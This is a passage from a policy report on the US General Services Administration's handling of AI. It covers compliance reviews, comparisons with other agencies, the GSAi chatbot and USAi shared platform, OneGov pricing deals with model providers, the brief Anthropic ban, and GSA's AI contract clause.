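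If GSA finds that a deployed system doesn't comply, the EDGE Board and the Chief Information Officer's staff issue a termination order, revoke access, stop the system and secure or destroy its data. An incident team then reviews what went wrong, and GSA announces the reasons for the shutdown. The plan doesn't include a deadline or specify who can suspend a system before the board acts, which could matter if Login.gov began rejecting thousands of genuine users outside working hours.

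Terminating a system also depends on GSA noticing the problem. GSA says it tracks AI systems "at the network level" and has automated alerts for deviations from its standards. Network data can show that a system is down or sending data somewhere unusual, but it probably won't show that a face matcher performs worse for one group. GSA says, as it did in 2024, that it is "developing a strategy" to better monitor behaviour and performance.

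### GSA beside other agencies

After the September 2025 deadline, FedScoop reporters looked for every agency's plan and compared the ones they found. Their article, *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025), covers roughly 20 plans and 14 strategies from 22 agencies. They found neither a plan nor a strategy for nine of the roughly two dozen large agencies, so the comparison includes little information about the agencies that were slowest to publish.

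The most common barriers were poor data and inadequate IT infrastructure, and GSA was one of five agencies that cited both. Many agencies also lacked staff with AI skills. The Energy Department, like GSA, repeated its 2024 answer almost word for word. The Transportation Department had named no specific barriers in 2024, but now listed access to computing tools, data that wasn't ready for AI, and slow security and compliance processes.

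Agencies differed more in how they identify high-impact AI. Transportation has a committee that advises its chief data and AI officer on whether a use could significantly affect rights or safety. Staff must also use a central system that tracks those determinations, along with waivers and plans for reducing risk. Energy set up a working group, which wrote a checklist for deciding whether a use is high-impact. GSA's review team, rubric and board may work just as well, but its plan gives less detail on how the agency decides.

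FedScoop found that no agency had affirmatively said it approved a waiver. It named only four agencies as confirming that they had no use cases requiring one: Labor, Veterans Affairs, the Export-Import Bank, and the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency. GSA should have received some credit too, since it stated that it had issued no waivers. That statement is slightly different, because an agency could need a waiver and not yet have granted it. But because FedScoop's list omits GSA, it undercounts the agencies that disclosed whether they had issued waivers.

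### Compliance since April 2026

FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had met the 3 April 2026 deadline for the minimum practices (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). A GSA spokesperson said the agency had not needed to terminate any use case for noncompliance. This could mean that Login.gov passed every test or that GSA's reviews missed a problem.

GSA was also late with its inventory. FedScoop (2026) reported that the administration had moved the deadline for publishing inventories from 2 December 2025 to 28 January 2026 because of the government shutdown. GSA still didn't post one when other agencies did, and the inventory it later published doesn't sort use cases by risk level.

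A FedScoop newsletter lists GSA among the agencies that fulfilled the requirements for high-impact AI. This is weak evidence because the list also includes NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to the full article, NASA hadn't completed an independent review of its one high-impact use, and the EPA's one deployed high-impact use hadn't met all the requirements.

Transportation and Energy show that a detailed written process doesn't guarantee good reporting. Transportation didn't answer the reporters or post an updated inventory. Energy removed two deployed uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistants from the high-impact category, which exempted them from the minimum practices. That may have been right for general office tools. Energy also reported waiving independent review for a document search tool, which is odd because it had classed the tool as not high-impact.

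Federal agencies reported 445 high-impact AI uses for 2025, according to Government Executive (2026). AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside count based on OMB's combined file, found that about 71% of these had no stated answer on pre-deployment testing. Only 16 had an established appeals process. An agency may have done the testing without reporting it, but a missing answer leaves the public without evidence that it did.

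GSA doesn't appear in AI Analytics' table of agencies with high-impact uses. If the table is correct, GSA called Login.gov high-impact in its strategy but didn't label it that way in the data it gave OMB. But the table may be incomplete, since its rows add up to only 443.

The Department of Veterans Affairs has published much more than GSA. It filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and it retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. GSA could publish the same nine fields for Login.gov, which would at least show whether it claims to have finished each practice.

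## From GSAi to USAi: GSA as supplier of AI to other agencies

In its compliance plan, GSA calls itself a "Federal AI enabler", meaning an agency that offers shared AI services to the rest of the government. This role grew out of GSAi, a chatbot GSA built for its own staff.

### GSAi

GSA opened GSAi to all its staff in March 2025, after a pilot with 150 people and a wider release to about 1,500. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk’s DOGE is reportedly automating government tasks with an AI chatbot*, cited a Wired report that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, had sped up a project already months old. According to Engadget's *DOGE has reportedly started rolling out a custom chatbot*, users could choose Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 (the default), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 or Meta's Llama 3.2. GSA said it built the tool in-house because commercial ones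 might not meet the government's security and privacy requirements.

Whitman told GovCIO that GSAi had three parts: a chatbot for staff, an application programming interface (API) that let other software send requests to the same models, and an administration console. GSA used the console to monitor safety and compare how well the models performed, including on specialised work such as procurement.

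GSA limited what staff could do with the chatbot. In FedScoop's *GSA debuts new generative AI tool for workers*, an official said it was not for official agency decisions and had no access to GSA's internal knowledge bases. It also had controls to keep staff from sharing personal or sensitive information. GSA logged the prompts but didn't classify the conversations as federal records. These limits made the tool safer but less useful, since a contracting officer could use it to polish a paragraph but not to look anything up in the contract file.

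The launch came during mass layoffs, when many federal workers feared that DOGE would use AI to monitor or replace them. The official said GSA was measuring the tool by adoption, not by hours or workers saved.

Adoption was modest at first. GSA's *Evaluating Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) chat tools* found from usage logs that 3,959 employees, about 35% of staff, tried the chatbot in its first five weeks. The median user sent six prompts. About 9% of all staff used it weekly and 2% at least daily. In a survey of 281 employees, the top barriers to using it more were inaccurate content and poor output quality, each chosen by 33%, and 52% complained that it wasn't integrated into their existing work.

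FedScoop reported that Stephen Ehikian, then GSA's acting head, claimed a much higher figure, with nearly half of staff using GSAi daily. Use may have grown after the evaluators collected their logs in April, but it would have had to grow more than twentyfold to match his claim. The logs are better evidence, at least for the early weeks.

### From internal chatbot to shared platform

In 2025, according to FedScoop, Whitman said GSA was looking at how to offer the chatbot across government and called this the "next iteration" of GSAi. GSA launched the result, USAi, in August.

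In its compliance plan, published the following month, GSA describes an AI tool with a chatbot, API integrations and an admin console, and says the tool is "being considered" for use across government. The tool is almost certainly GSAi, though the plan never mentions GSAi by name. The preceding paragraph of the plan describes USAi as already launched, so GSA probably wrote the "being considered" sentence before August and didn't update it.

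USAi has the same three parts as GSAi. GSA's *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi* describes a six-month trial in which GSA signed an agreement with each partner agency and gave it a dedicated environment. GSA charged nothing at first, so agencies could try several models before deciding what to buy. Managers can run standard tests in the console, compare models side by side, and see how much their staff use them.

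GSA is also a customer of USAi, which supplies the first two of the three tiers in Whitman's strategy:

| Tier | Examples at GSA | Source of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbot | Drafting documents, summarising meetings, answering new employees' questions | USAi's chatbot |
| 2. API | Drafting procurement text, correcting errors in large datasets, "co-pilots" for contracting officers | USAi's API |
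| 3. Embedded AI | Login.gov face matching, help-desk routing, forecasts of buildings' energy use | Features inside other products |

The tiers mostly reflect how staff access the AI, not how much harm it could do. Face matching, GSA's clearest high-impact use, is in the third tier, but so is help-desk routing. An agency could also build a high-impact tool in the second tier.

### Prices, security and training

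Besides USAi, GSA offers other agencies price agreements, faster security approval, and training and guidance.

The price agreements come under OneGov, a programme in which GSA negotiates with technology companies on behalf of the whole government. In August 2025, GSA announced that Anthropic would provide Claude to agencies in all three branches of government for up to a year at $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). Executive agencies could order it through the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. OpenAI and Google also had temporary OneGov offers.

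AI services can get faster security approval through FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services as secure enough for government use. Companies normally needed an agency to sponsor their application, but at the end of 2025 GSA (2025) described removing that requirement for AI services and giving priority to chatbots that federal workers would use routinely. It expected the first three approvals under the new process, FedRAMP 20x, in January 2026. These were at the "Low" level, meant for systems where a breach would do limited harm, so an agency with more sensitive data would need a service approved at a higher level.

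GSA also runs a training series for federal employees, with separate tracks for technical staff, buyers and leaders. Its AI Community of Practice meets online every month, and its AI Guide for Government contains advice and case studies. In its purchasing guidance, GSA advises agencies to reuse another agency's security authorisation where they can. These resources cost little to share and seem useful, but the plan includes no attendance figures or results.

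### Joint testing with NIST

In the strategy, Whitman wrote that GSA was preparing to test leading models for robustness, resistance to attack, and bias. Its partners would be the AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had by then become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and a Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency team that attacks systems to find their weaknesses.

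GSA and CAISI signed a formal agreement six months later. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), dated 18 March, said CAISI would help develop ways to evaluate performance, security and functionality on USAi. GSA promised hands-on testing in real federal workflows, plus guidelines and checklists for other agencies. Neither announcement mentions bias or the cybersecurity agency.

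It is unclear whether the testing took place, because both announcements describe future work and no results of joint tests seem to be public. The two agencies may have tested models privately, but other agencies can't rely on results they haven't seen.

### Users and fees

More than 20 agencies had access to USAi by December 2025, according to FedTech (2025), though Whitman thought it was "too early to tell" what difference it had made. In June 2026, MeriTalk reported that the number had passed 25 and that GSA wanted to add 60 more by the end of the year. That was ambitious, since GSA had taken ten months to reach 25. These counts don't show how many people in each agency use the platform.

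GSA has released little information about how agencies benefit from USAi. In February 2026 it planned to publish results from the program, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says* (2026). In May, Whitman told a conference that the value of giving everyone a chatbot was still unknown. He hoped USAi's usage data would help determine it, MeriTalk reported. The data already showed a wide gap between heavy and light users, so Whitman argued that agencies should pay for what they use instead of buying everyone a licence.

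By then, GSA was planning to charge for USAi. Its budget for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, included a cost-recovery model. On 2 September, Will (2026) reported in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* that agencies would pay a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs". "Passthrough" suggests that GSA adds no markup to what it pays for the models. GSA did not answer Will's request for pricing details.

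### Anthropic's removal and return

GSAi began with models from Anthropic and Meta. By the time of the compliance plan, GSA also named OpenAI and Google as providers on USAi. The biggest change to the providers since then was made for political reasons.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, accusing the company of endangering the military. GSA announced the same day that it was removing Anthropic from USAi and the Multiple Award Schedule. A senior GSA official also said the agency had terminated Anthropic's OneGov deal, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

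The ban lasted about a month. On 26 March a federal court in California paused it with a preliminary injunction, and GSA restored Anthropic's earlier status on USAi and the schedule. FedScoop later reported that a judge had ruled that the attempts to punish and ban the company were unlawful.

### The end of the $1 deals

The introductory OneGov offers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all due to expire at the end of September 2026. OpenAI was the first of the three to agree to new terms. Will (2026), in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, reported that agencies would now pay according to use instead of paying a flat fee.

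Anthropic first extended its old offer by a month. *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month* (Robles, 2026) gave the price as $1 per user, whereas GSA had originally announced $1 per agency. On 27 October, Anthropic replaced the offer with a 40% discount that had no minimum spend and was also open to state, local, tribal and territorial governments (*Expanding our partnership with GSA*, Anthropic, 2026).

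Anthropic estimates that the discounts will save the government $1 billion. At 40% off, that implies the government would pay $1.5 billion for purchases worth $2.5 billion at full price, so the estimate assumes heavy use. Anthropic also reports that use by federal civilian agencies has grown about twentyfold in a year, though much of that growth came while Claude cost almost nothing.

### The AI contract clause

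GSA also writes some of the rules under which the government buys AI. Around the start of October 2026, it issued a contract clause on AI. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), GSA used a "deviation", which lets it put the clause in new contracts immediately, before it completes formal rulemaking.

GSA had revised the clause once by August, but technology companies still objected. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the critics. They worried that the clause might exclude open-source AI and disliked its "unbiased AI principles", OMB's label in M-26-04 for truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

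The first objection seems especially relevant to USAi. Excluding open models would give agencies fewer to choose from, and GSA offered one, Meta's Llama, when it launched GSAi. The second objection is harder for GSA to accept in full because M-26-04 requires those principles in new LLM contracts.

GSA took some of the public comments into account in the October version. Will (2026) found in *‘Hallelujah’* that some earlier commenters were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

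### Is one central supplier a good idea?

The best argument for USAi is that it saves agencies from repeating the same work. Ryan Palmer, GSA's lead AI architect, says the platform spares them months of security authorisation and long trials that rapid progress in AI can make pointless. *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (Bracken, 2026) reports that Palmer wants GSA to do the "boring" work of buying and testing so other agencies can start using AI quickly. Palmer is promoting GSA's own product, but the argument is plausible, especially for small agencies with few security or contract specialists.

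GovWin IQ's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request* describes a report that cites GSA's USAi purchase as a good example of buying AI. The team wrote clear terms on who owns the data, and said it ran reliability tests before awarding multi-year contracts.

Choice among models matters more to developers and to agencies deciding what to buy than to ordinary chatbot users, since 82% of the users in GSA's 2025 evaluation used only the default model. Whitman points out that many agencies have contracts with only one or two large cloud companies, which limits the models they can access.

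It is harder to persuade agencies to use USAi now that the introductory prices have ended. Agencies that got used to free or nearly free AI have to find money for it, and Will has suggested that "behavioral dependency" could lock federal workers in. Usage-based pricing is still fairer to agencies that use little AI, and Anthropic's new deal has no minimum spend, which makes it easier to leave. But bills are harder to predict, particularly when software sends requests automatically, and Whitman himself warned that spending on APIs "can get out of hand real quick".

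The Anthropic ban shows both the value and the risk of a shared platform. An agency with several models in one place can switch more easily when it loses one. But GSA runs both the platform and the main purchasing catalogue, so it could remove a company from both on the same day, however many models USAi offered.

GSA also needs enough staff to run all this. The Technology Transformation Services, GSA's technology arm, helped build both GSAi and USAi, but GSA shrank it in 2025 and closed 18F. Whitman said in May 2026 that GSA was still working out how big the USAi team needed to be. The new fees could pay for more people, but if GSA adds dozens of agencies before it hires them, support and testing will probably get worse.

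GSA sells USAi and also tests the models on it. It has a good reason to find faults because it uses the platform for its own work, but as the seller it also has a reason to play them down. The CAIO's double role could create a similar conflict inside the agency. If GSA does pass on usage costs without a markup, it gains little from steering customers towards expensive models, but it still needs enough agencies to pay the platform fee. Whitman has said that agencies can succeed with AI outside USAi, which is somewhat reassuring, but published test results from CAISI would be much more so.

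USAi looks like a good deal for a small agency that would otherwise have to buy and secure AI alone. For a large department with its own cloud contracts, the value of USAi depends on the fee and on whether GSA's tests are better than the department's own.

### High-impact AI on USAi

An agency that uses USAi still has to decide whether each of its uses is high-impact. M-25-21 makes the agency using the AI responsible for the minimum practices, and GSA's approval of a model doesn't replace them. A FedRAMP authorisation covers security, so it isn't evidence that a model gives accurate or fair answers.

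Suppose a housing agency uses USAi's API to build a tool that ranks applicants for rent support. The tool would probably be high-impact, because it affects access to a government programme. The agency could start with the console's bias and performance figures, but those describe a general model. The agency would still have to test the finished tool with its own instructions and realistic applications, write an impact assessment, train its caseworkers, and give rejected applicants a human review where appropriate.

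A caseworker could paste an application into the chatbot, ask whether to approve it, and follow the answer. That might amount to a high-impact use even though nobody built or registered a tool for it. Usage dashboards could show the agency how often its staff use the chatbot, but not necessarily which decisions they use it for. The agency would need clear rules for its caseworkers and a way to check that they follow them.
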